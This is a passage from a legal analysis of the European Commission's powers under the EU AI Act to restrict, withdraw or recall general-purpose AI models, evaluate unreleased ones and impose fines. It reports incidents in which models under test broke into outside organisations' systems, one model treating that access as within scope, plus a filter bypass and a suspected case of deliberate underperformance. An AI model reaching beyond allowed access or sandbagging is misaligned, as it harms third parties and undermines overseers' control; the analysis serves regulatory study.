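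The comparison has limits. The Court found the power in the main law and did not allow the Commission to create it through implementing rules. EU lawmakers have since written interim measures into competition law and the Digital Services Act, so they may have deliberately left such measures out of the AI Act's section on model providers.

The provision is easiest to defend as an urgent way of using Article 93, with the same requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. If the Commission uses the provision, it would be safer citing Article 93 as well and limiting the measure to a few weeks. An order would also be more likely to survive in court if the Commission had evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, as CCIA Europe's fallback proposal would require.

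Uuk asked for two changes that the Commission did not make. One was to confirm in the text that interim measures cover models already on sale. They probably do anyway, because the Act's definition of making a model available covers continuing supply as well as the first release. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the Act, gives that definition as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business.

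He also wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after it opens proceedings, and called the existing limit "an arbitrary constraint". The limit could soon matter, because Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If these are fining proceedings, the Commission could no longer order interim measures over the same conduct once it opened them, and would have to rely on Article 93.

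### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The definitions resemble those in older laws on toys and machines. The difference is easy to see with a dangerous toaster, which shops stop selling in a withdrawal and customers send back in a recall.

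If the Commission applied the same meanings to models, the effect would depend on how each model reaches its users.

| How people use the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's servers, through an app or API | Block some functions or customers | Stop serving the model in the EU | In practice the same as withdrawal |
| As a licensed copy on a customer's own computers | Limit who may buy a licence | Stop selling licences | Require customers to delete their copies, if the contract allows it |
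| As open weights that anyone can download | Limit downloads from the official page | Remove the files from the official page | Ask users to delete their copies |

When a model runs on the provider's servers, withdrawing it and recalling it are almost the same act, because every answer the model gives is a new supply of the service. The provider can stop the service within hours and check whether it has stopped.

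Recalling a model with open weights would achieve very little. The provider does not know who has the files and cannot disable them, and other people may have uploaded copies or modified versions elsewhere. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make a hosting platform delete those copies. CCIA Europe was right about recall when it warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models".

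Withdrawing open weights may still do some good, because many businesses would avoid a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and casual users would find it harder to obtain. Withdrawal would do little to stop a determined criminal. Milder measures also work badly, since the provider cannot add a filter to copies on other people's computers, and users can remove a filter that is already there. The Commission therefore needs to find any serious danger in these models before release or very soon afterwards.

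Hosted models present a different difficulty because providers replace them so often. Pandit's objection, that a company can say it has moved on to another model, applies most strongly here. An order has to identify the model it covers, and one that named only a single version could be out of date within weeks. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report in the German outlet heise that Cornelißen cites. The Commission could define the model in its order to include later versions with the same weakness. But Article 93 refers to "the model", and the Commission might have to start again for a genuinely new one.

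### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The most useful recent evidence of the effects of a sudden withdrawal comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

According to Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on 12 June that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

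The government pointed to a way to get past the filters, but it did not publish the directive or disclose a specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter against the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

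The episode shows that a provider can take a hosted model offline almost at once, and that a partial order can become a total one. The directive covered foreigners, but Americans lost access too because the company had no way to tell them apart. An EU order would probably be easier to confine, since companies already know the countries where they bill their customers and can block connections from a region. Even so, the Commission should ask a provider which users it can technically separate before wording a restriction.

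Anthropic fixed the specific weakness in less than three weeks and the models returned, so the withdrawal did not have to be permanent to serve its purpose. Perez argues that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this return stage. Of the forty legal and policy instruments he surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none of them fully explained when a system could start again. Article 93 also does not set out how a provider can get a withdrawn model back on the market. The Commission could fill this gap by stating in each order what the provider has to fix and who will check the repair.

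An EU order could probably cause more economic damage than this case did. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have built much on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm, using two language models to classify them. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In incidents with AI agents where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, and less often the legal authority. Article 93 gives the Commission legal authority, but this is of limited use if a provider cannot halt its own agents. Perez proposes a general duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. After an evaluation, the Commission could impose a similar duty on a single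 provider to reduce risk.

### Businesses that depend on a model

A withdrawal would also hurt businesses that had no part in the problem. PPC Land gives the example of marketing campaigns that rely on another company's AI tools and would stop working if the Commission suspended the model. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult these businesses, give them notice or compensate them.

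Their losses should still affect what counts as "appropriate". Where a danger is serious but not immediate, the Commission could stop new sales first and give existing customers a few months to change. It could also restrict only the risky function. If customers would switch to another model with the same weakness, as Anthropic's argument in June implied, withdrawing one model might achieve little. The Commission would then do better to require the same safeguard from several providers.

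Withdrawing a model can still be justified. Businesses also suffer if a model they rely on leaks their data or attacks their systems, and they may be unable to detect the fault themselves.

Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to prepare for one. He recommends that developers build their software so that they can change models by editing a setting instead of rewriting the product. He also recommends that project managers list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and practise switching to a second provider or to a model on their own servers. Such preparation also reduces the harm an order would do, which makes the order easier for the Commission to justify.

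### The threat of recall and the measures so far

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Regnier answered a journalist's question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen reports that he first mentioned evaluating models and requiring providers to reduce risks, then added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He named no model that might face a recall. The order of his answer suggests that the Commission regards removal as a last resort, although Article 93 does not require it to try the other measures first.

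By early December the Commission had not announced any measures under Article 93, binding commitments or interim measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Without an evaluation, it cannot yet order either company to reduce a systemic risk. It could accept commitments much sooner if the AI Office opened a structured dialogue and the companies offered them.

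## Whether the powers reach models that have not been released

Evaluating the models behind the 2026 incidents would raise a question the Commission has so far been able to avoid, which is whether the AI Act applies to models before their release. The Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market, but these models were being tested, and some may never have been on sale. If the Act does not apply before release, the Commission may be unable to inspect a model or demand safer tests, even after the model has broken into another organisation's systems.

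### The testing incidents and who reported them

Models under test reached outside organisations' systems at least five times in 2026. The table covers four of these cases. In another, a model called Muse Spark broke into outside systems during an evaluation, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

| Company | Date | Outside systems | Reporting to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
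| OpenAI | May 2026 | RubyGems, the software library | No incident report |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face | Incident report |
| Anthropic | Public by the end of July 2026 | Three organisations | Gave documents voluntarily |
| Google | Public on 18 September 2026 | Three companies | Unclear |

Faisal (2026), citing a Bloomberg report in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that the Hugging Face hack happened during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI published its own full account on 26 August. Google's Gemini model was also taking a cybersecurity test when it entered three companies' systems. Soares reports that Google said the model had treated its access as within the scope of the test.

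The RubyGems incident became public only because independent researchers published their findings on 11 September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for weaknesses to exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

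OpenAI's duty to report depends partly on how serious the incident was, because Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents". The definition in Article 3(49) covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). If OpenAI's account is right, the RubyGems incident might fall below that threshold. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty narrowly, since the hack it did report seems to be its most serious known incident. A narrow reading is harder to defend for a signatory of the Code of Practice, which expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

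The Code also directs signatories to take account of "near misses", which the Act does not mention. Hennis points out that near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, but the Code's reporting rules cover only serious incidents. A company could therefore learn from a near miss without telling the AI Office about it.

Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki episode, but Euractiv reports that it did not. The report that the Commission confirmed in September may have been the one about Hugging Face.

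The Hugging Face report does not show that OpenAI accepts that the Act applies to models still being tested. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a company can file a report as a precaution.

### The case for reach

The Commission told Soares that systemic-risk duties begin with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training when a model acquires its general abilities from a very large dataset.

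The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whether the work takes place before or after release. They do so because developers keep changing a model after pre-training, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The provider must manage systemic risks throughout, with more thorough checks before important decisions. The ordinary duties are narrower, since the guidelines require technical documentation only for models that a provider places on the market.

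The Act gives the Commission two good arguments that its powers reach unreleased models. First, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Second, the Act requires early notification of models that will cross the threshold for systemic risk. Because companies plan their computing needs in advance, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and to notify the Commission then if the estimate crosses the threshold. It would be odd for lawmakers to require such early notice of a model that the Act did not yet cover.

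The Code of Practice goes further. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, says signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout a model's lifecycle, so the AI Office should hear about a serious security breach even if the company never releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) highlights this rule. But the Code is voluntary, and it cannot extend the Act to models that lawmakers left out.

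There is also a practical reason to apply the duty to reduce risks before a model is released. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. A duty that began only at release would not have applied then, when changing the training could have helped most.

### The case against

In the Huxiu article, Zhang Ying bases the opposing case on the Act's definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models used before release for "research, development or prototyping activities" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market. These definitions suggest that a company testing an unreleased model is not a provider and does not yet have a general-purpose AI model, so the duties in Chapter V do not apply to it.

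Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, supports this reading. It covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97 in the preamble adds that the duties for models apply "once" the models are on the market.

Much of the lifecycle language comes from the recitals and the guidelines. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, as Pistillo notes. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

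Gori's description of the Act as product legislation also suggests that the powers may not cover unreleased models, because such a law normally applies once a product reaches the market. He told Soares that experts do not yet agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers during testing. Even Benifei, who thinks the powers are strong enough, spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". According to Constantin, lawyers cited by Euronews take a firmer view than Gori and say that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers.

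Article 2 contains two exemptions that could matter here, and they differ greatly in breadth.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) describes this exemption as very narrow and warns that researchers cannot easily foresee when their work will become product development. Testing a commercial model does not make it a scientific one, so Article 2(6) probably does not cover the models in the 2026 incidents.

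Pistillo reaches a similar view by comparing the Act with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which also treats scientific research more leniently than product research. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The closest equivalents in AI might be small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, or models built to study how neural networks work. Research to improve a commercial model's training would count as product research. The comparison has limits, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. But if controlled conditions are part of the reason for leniency, the case for extending it to a test that lets agents into other companies' systems is weak.

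Article 2(8) is a much greater obstacle for the Commission. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models or systems before they reach the market or enter service, and it does not require a scientific purpose. Pistillo considers it unclear which activities this covers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published two summaries of his analysis that differ on this point. *All Governances Papers* gives only experimentation and planning as examples, while the other summary also lists pre-training and the later training that improves a model. If pre-training is exempt, the Commission cannot easily argue that a provider's duties start at pre-training.

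The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could therefore argue that a test is no longer exempt once agents reach real systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and agents reaching real systems by accident would hardly fit that definition.

Neither side's reading fits every provision. The rule on early notification makes little sense if the Act does not apply to a model until its release, and the exclusion of development work in Article 3(63) means very little for the largest models if all the systemic-risk duties begin with pre-training. A court might adopt an intermediate reading, on which the Commission could not intervene before a model's release in the EU but could afterwards examine its whole history, including how the provider had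 tested it, and penalise failures. This would respect the definition and give some effect to the word "development" in Article 55, although early notification would remain hard to explain.

The Commission therefore has a strong legal case for examining a model that is already on the EU market in some form. For other models, its case depends on how and where the company uses them.

### An unreleased successor to a released model

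Suppose a company sells a model in the EU and is testing a stronger version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the two count as the same model if the company made the new version by further training the one already on sale. The Commission can then request information about the new version, evaluate it and, if the evaluation reveals a serious risk, order the company to reduce that risk.

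If the company trains the successor in a new pre-training run, the successor is a separate model. The Commission could still send the company a request for information, because the company is the provider of the older model. Questions about the successor would have to help the Commission determine whether the company is meeting its existing duties, for example by following the safety framework it applies to all its models. The Commission could evaluate the successor only if a provider's duties begin with pre-training, which is disputed. Without an evaluation, the Commission could not order the company to reduce the successor's risks.

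The training history of the models in the 2026 incidents could therefore determine whether the powers reach them. Huxiu says OpenAI's models were internal and not intended for release, but an internal model may come from the same pre-training run as a product on sale. The companies can easily tell the Commission which runs their models came from.

Even if the Act applies to a successor, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall it is of little use during testing, because the provider is not yet supplying it to anyone. To make testing safer, the Commission would have to order the provider to reduce the risk, or accept a binding commitment from the provider. Pandit's suggestion of limiting a model's internet access until its provider has solved a safety problem would require one of these measures.

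### A model that only staff use

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 report by METR, which found that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper note that staff may work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and that the model may be able to read the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem, because there are no customers or independent researchers to report it.

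Pistillo's best argument for covering unreleased models has three steps. To make a model useful, a company usually connects it to tools and other software, which turns it into an AI system. If the company supplies that system for its own use in the EU, it puts the system into service. Under Recital 97, when a provider puts its own system into service, the model inside counts as placed on the market. A model could therefore be legally on the market even if no customer had ever used it.

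The argument relies heavily on a recital and weakens the distinction in Article 2 between placing a model on the market and putting a system into service. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company would struggle to claim this exception for a model that writes the code behind its products. Kwon and Casper cite an estimate by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code.

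Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would produce a strange result. The Act could apply to a company's internal system if it ran on a weak, specialised model, but not if it ran on the company's most capable model. This is a good reason to prefer his reading, at least for models that staff use for everyday work. It is a weaker reason for models that staff only test, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system enters service.

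The system must also be for use "in the Union". Pistillo's argument therefore works if a company gives the model to employees in an EU office, but its second step fails if only employees in California use it.

If the argument succeeds, the Commission can use all of its powers, including an order to stop making the model available in the EU. It may still struggle to know when to use them. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code ties detailed reports on a model to its release, so for an internal model the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework. Officials can demand more only if they know the model exists. The early notification rule should help with the largest models, provided companies accept that it applies to models they plan to keep internal.

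### A model released only outside the EU

A company could also sell a model in the United States and block customers in Europe. The lifecycle argument does not help the Commission here, because it concerns when a provider's duties begin, not where they apply. The model would not be on the EU market unless it was included in another company's product there, which the Future of Life Institute suggests might happen.

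An attack on a European organisation would not change this. Article 2 extends the Act to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, but it does not mention models. The Commission could still question the company if the company sold another model in Europe and the answers were relevant to that model's compliance, but it could not evaluate the blocked model or order changes to it.

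This may let companies avoid the AI Office's scrutiny by giving up their European sales. It also makes it important to know which versions are on sale in the EU. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to answer that question in September.

Soares notes that incidents like the one involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face can trigger laws other than the AI Act, and Zhang observes that a person who did what the models did would have committed several crimes. But a criminal case would mainly address past conduct, whereas the AI Office's powers are also meant to prevent future incidents.

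The table gives the most plausible result in each case, assuming the model has systemic risk and the company already sells another model in the EU.

| Unreleased model | Request information | Evaluate | Order risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes, after an evaluation |
| Successor from a new pre-training run | Yes, if relevant to the company's existing duties | Disputed | Disputed |
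| In everyday use by staff in the EU | Yes | Probably | Probably, after an evaluation |
| In use only by staff outside the EU | Yes, if relevant to the company's existing duties | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Released only outside the EU | Yes, if relevant to the company's existing duties | No, unless it enters the EU in another product | No, with the same exception |

### What would settle the question

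The Commission could test its position by demanding access to an unreleased model. The decision would have to state its legal basis, so the company would know which reading of the Act it had to accept or contest. The formal cases that Bloomberg expects against OpenAI and Anthropic could also raise the question of whether the powers reach unreleased models.

The Commission might prefer to avoid the question of whether its powers reach unreleased models. It could instead ask whether the companies followed the safety frameworks that also cover their released models, or whether they reported serious incidents involving released models on time. Such a case would be easier to win, but it would leave the question unresolved.

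Revised guidelines would be quicker than a case. The European Commission has promised to update the current ones when technology or the market changes. It could explain how the lifecycle rule fits with Articles 2(8) and 3(63), when internal use counts as placing on the market, and whether an escape from a test is a serious incident, so that companies would know what the AI Office expected of them. But the Commission has already stated its general view, and a company that rejects it is unlikely to be persuaded by a more detailed version.

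EU lawmakers could remove most of the doubt by amending Article 2 to mention internal use. Kwon and Casper describe two American laws that such a rule could follow, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

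These laws also have gaps. Some of their duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Regulators also receive summaries without the test data needed to check them. An EU amendment could avoid these problems by defining internal use precisely and giving the AI Office the test data. It may not come soon, however, because Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

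Only the EU's courts can settle what the current text means, and only if someone brings a case. A company that wants good relations with the AI Office might let it test an unreleased model while denying that the law requires this. The Office would get its results, but the legal question would remain open if another company refused.

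## Fines, hearings and court review

A company that refuses to let the AI Office test a model risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, and it can ask the EU's courts to cancel that fine. Refusing could therefore lead to a court ruling on what the Act means, but it could be expensive for the company. The Commission both investigates companies and decides whether to punish them, and industry bodies worry that it gives them too little chance to respond. Supporters of firm enforcement worry that a fine will come years after the model has left the market.

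### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as of July 2026, gives four grounds for a fine. The Commission may fine a provider that has:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
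- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

A provider can commit the last three offences even if its model is safe and its documents are in order. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to decide in advance who will handle a formal request, who will check the answer for accuracy and when to involve lawyers.

On all four grounds, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The article does not define these words, but EU competition law uses the same test. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company meets this test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if it did not know it was breaking the law. A law firm's advice that the conduct was legal was no defence.

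If the courts read Article 101 the same way, the answer to Gori's question is fairly clear. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that it never wanted an accident if it knew or should have known that its precautions were inadequate. A company that kept using a test environment after an agent had escaped from it would find it hard to deny negligence. A company that withheld an unreleased model because its lawyers thought the Act did not apply would also risk a fine. If the lawyers were wrong, the reasonableness of their view might reduce the fine but would probably not prevent it.

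### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million | 3.75% |
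| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The fixed amount of €15 million makes the maximum fine larger relative to turnover for small companies, and Article 101 sets no lower maximum for them. But the Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so a start-up with a missing document is unlikely to be fined close to that amount.

The same ceiling applies to all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures probably come from the Act's general penalty rules, which set a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (DLA Piper, 2025). A lower ceiling would encourage providers to conceal evidence. For example, a company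 with a turnover of €10 billion that expected a €300 million fine for poor security could limit its exposure to €100 million by withholding the evidence.

Article 101 leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. It refers only to the turnover of "providers", and large companies often provide their models through a subsidiary. In competition cases, the courts usually treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. Christoph assumes the same here when he puts Alphabet's maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The Commission would surely argue for this reading, since a company could otherwise reduce its fine by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

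The "preceding" year is most naturally read as the year before the decision, as in competition law. On that reading, delay can expose a fast-growing provider to a larger fine. If a company's turnover rose from €4 billion to €10 billion in a year, a decision one year later would raise the ceiling from €120 million to €300 million.

When setting a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how these commitments affect the amount. A company that signed the Code of Practice and made a serious effort to follow it should pay less than one that made no effort. But a signatory that ignored a specific promise would find it harder to claim that it did not know what the AI Office expected.

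For any company with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales. That may be too little to deter a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model a month before its rivals. The threat of losing the EU market is probably a stronger deterrent, and a fine can also lead to customer lawsuits and bad publicity. For breaches that save little money, such as leaving a document unpublished, even a small fraction of the maximum fine should be enough to deter companies.

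Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that refused to correct a breach. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in the sentence on setting the amount of a fine, but Uuk points out that neither the Act nor the draft procedural rules gave the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final Implementing Regulation mentions the payments in its rules on time limits but does not explain them either. A court would be unlikely to uphold a penalty with so little legal basis, so for now the Commission would do better to fine a persistent offender again.

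### Whether the first year's conduct counts

Providers of new models had to comply with the rules for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission does not address in its FAQ whether it can now punish breaches from that year. The most serious known incidents happened before August 2026, so the answer affects the cases that Bloomberg expects against OpenAI and Anthropic.

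DLA Piper notes that most of the Act's penalty provisions took effect in August 2025, but lawmakers postponed the penalties for model providers, set out in Article 101, until 2 August 2026. Breaches by providers during the year in between were unlawful, but Article 101 did not yet apply to them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when a person committed an offence.

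The Commission could defend a fine for conduct before August 2026 by arguing that the Act had set out the fines in 2024, so providers knew what to expect. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice let the Commission apply stricter fining guidelines to a cartel that had operated before their publication, because companies could have foreseen that fines might rise. But the Commission already had the power to fine cartels when those companies broke the law. It had no such power over model providers before August 2026, so it probably cannot fine them for conduct that ended before then.

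Many breaches continued past 2 August 2026. If a provider had no copyright policy in May and still had none in September, the Commission could fine it for the period from 2 August. The same reasoning may apply to the RubyGems incident. The escape in May was over long before the Commission had its powers, but if OpenAI had a duty to report it, that duty did not lapse in August. A security weakness that allowed a hack in July may also have lasted into the autumn.

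The Commission can still ask providers about the first year after the obligations began in August 2025, and a false answer given now is a new offence. For models placed on the market before that date, it has to wait until their later compliance deadline in August 2027 to enforce the obligations.

### The right to a hearing under Article 94

The AI Act itself contains little on providers' general procedural rights. Article 94 is a single sentence that gives them the rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, with any necessary adaptations (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, 2024). More specific rights in the AI Act take priority.

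Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order. It must send the decision to the company without delay and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. Before deciding, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. The authority can skip this step if health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

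These rights are most useful where the Implementing Regulation has no hearing rules, as with orders under Article 93. If the Commission wants a provider to add a safeguard or withdraw a model, it should first send its reasons and allow ten working days for a reply. For interim measures it could rely on urgency, but would have to hear the provider afterwards and promptly review the measure.

A provider may also have the right to a hearing before the Commission demands access to its model, but this is less certain. Article 18 covers "any" decision, and a demand for access takes the form of a decision. A provider could use this argument to answer AI & Partners' complaint that companies cannot contest the terms of access in advance. The Commission could reply that Article 94 calls for Article 18 to be adapted, and EU authorities do not usually hold a hearing before each investigative step. Waiting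 ten working days would rarely ruin an evaluation, so the Commission could avoid the dispute by sending the provider a draft of the terms first.

### From opening a case to the provider's reply

The Implementing Regulation sets out a fuller procedure for fines. The European Commission may open proceedings on any of the four grounds in Article 101. It can use its other powers, such as collecting documents and testing a model, before the company is formally under investigation. The regulation sets no deadline for opening or finishing a case.

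If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It must first let the complainant comment if a downstream provider's complaint led to the case. Uuk welcomed this right to comment.

If the Commission intends to fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, a written statement of the case against the provider. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, counted from the first working day after the findings arrive. If they arrive on Monday 1 February 2027, for example, the earliest possible deadline is the end of Monday 22 February.

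The reply can be up to 50 pages long. The annex to the regulation allows 4,700 characters a page, so the limit is 235,000 characters, or close to 40,000 words. Supporting documents do not count toward the limit if they are purely evidential and proportionate in length. A good lawyer can explain most defences within the limit, but a case about several models and dozens of tests might be hard to fit.

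The provider may reply in any official EU language and must translate evidence in any other language, such as Chinese. The reply must be accurate and complete, and include proof that its signatories can act for the company.

The provider can ask for more time, as it can with a demand for access. The Commission must take the right to be heard into account whenever it sets a deadline, so a court might find 21 days too short for a very complex file.

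The provider must submit its reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, and the reply counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. A reply uploaded late on the last evening and acknowledged the next morning could therefore be late, and the Commission does not have to consider late replies. Files that contain malware do not count as received, which could cause problems in a hacking case, where the logs may include malicious code that an agent wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about such a problem and allow reasonable time to fix it.

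### Who may see the evidence

A provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. Until then, it might not know who complained about it or what other companies have told the AI Office.

The provider then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider hires and names in advance, receive the full, unredacted file. They may not tell the provider what they have read. If one of them takes a job with the provider or another business in the same markets during the investigation or the three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must inform the Commission.

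This arrangement protects rivals' secrets but makes technical evidence harder to contest. In the earlier example of a coding model, testers compared the suspect model with a similar one that nobody suspected of deliberately underperforming. If that second model belonged to a competitor, its training details would probably be confidential. The provider's engineers could see the scores but might not be able to tell whether the comparison was fair. An outside expert could check, but would have to learn the provider's system in a few weeks and could not discuss the competitor's details with the provider's engineers.

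Within a week of getting access, outside advisers can ask the Commission for a version of a document that the company itself may read. They can also ask the Commission to admit more advisers. The Commission grants these requests only exceptionally and where the extra access is essential to the defence. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold a document from the advisers if the harm from disclosure would probably outweigh the benefit to the defence. It can at any time give them redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work.

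Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities are not open to inspection. The Commission can still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

Companies that supply documents must mark the information they consider confidential and may have to justify each claim. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives the company time to ask a court to block the disclosure.

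The rules protect complainants less clearly. Because businesses may fear reprisals from a supplier, Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential unless it gave reasons for disclosing them. The final text protects "other confidential information", which could include a name, but it doesn't presume that identities are confidential. Anyone who volunteers documents also agrees that the Commission may grant access to them in the case. A small company that depends on one model might reasonably decide not to complain.

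### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from the day it stops. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step to investigate that conduct, such as a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in the EU courts.

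Suppose a provider has no technical documentation when the Commission's powers take effect and completes it on 10 August 2026. The AI Office asks about the gap on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives for the first real requests. The case then proceeds very slowly.

| Event | Latest date for a fine |
|---|---|
| The breach ends on 10 August 2026 | August 2031 |
| The AI Office requests information on 24 August 2026 | August 2031, two weeks later than before |
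| It invites the provider to a structured dialogue in June 2030 | June 2035 |
| It opens proceedings in March 2034 | August 2036 |
| The provider spends 18 months challenging a decision in court | February 2038 |

Without a cap, opening proceedings in March 2034 would move the deadline for imposing a fine to March 2039. The cap limits the deadline to August 2036, ten years after the breach ended, and the court case extends that by 18 months, to February 2038.

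Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Enforcement steps restart this period, which pauses while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended payment.

Uuk supported these time limits as appropriate for complex investigations and consistent with other EU laws. However, they reduce the pressure on the AI Office to act quickly, because a single letter can restart the period. A provider could still complain of excessive delay, since the Charter requires EU institutions to handle a person's affairs within a reasonable time.

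### Review by the EU courts

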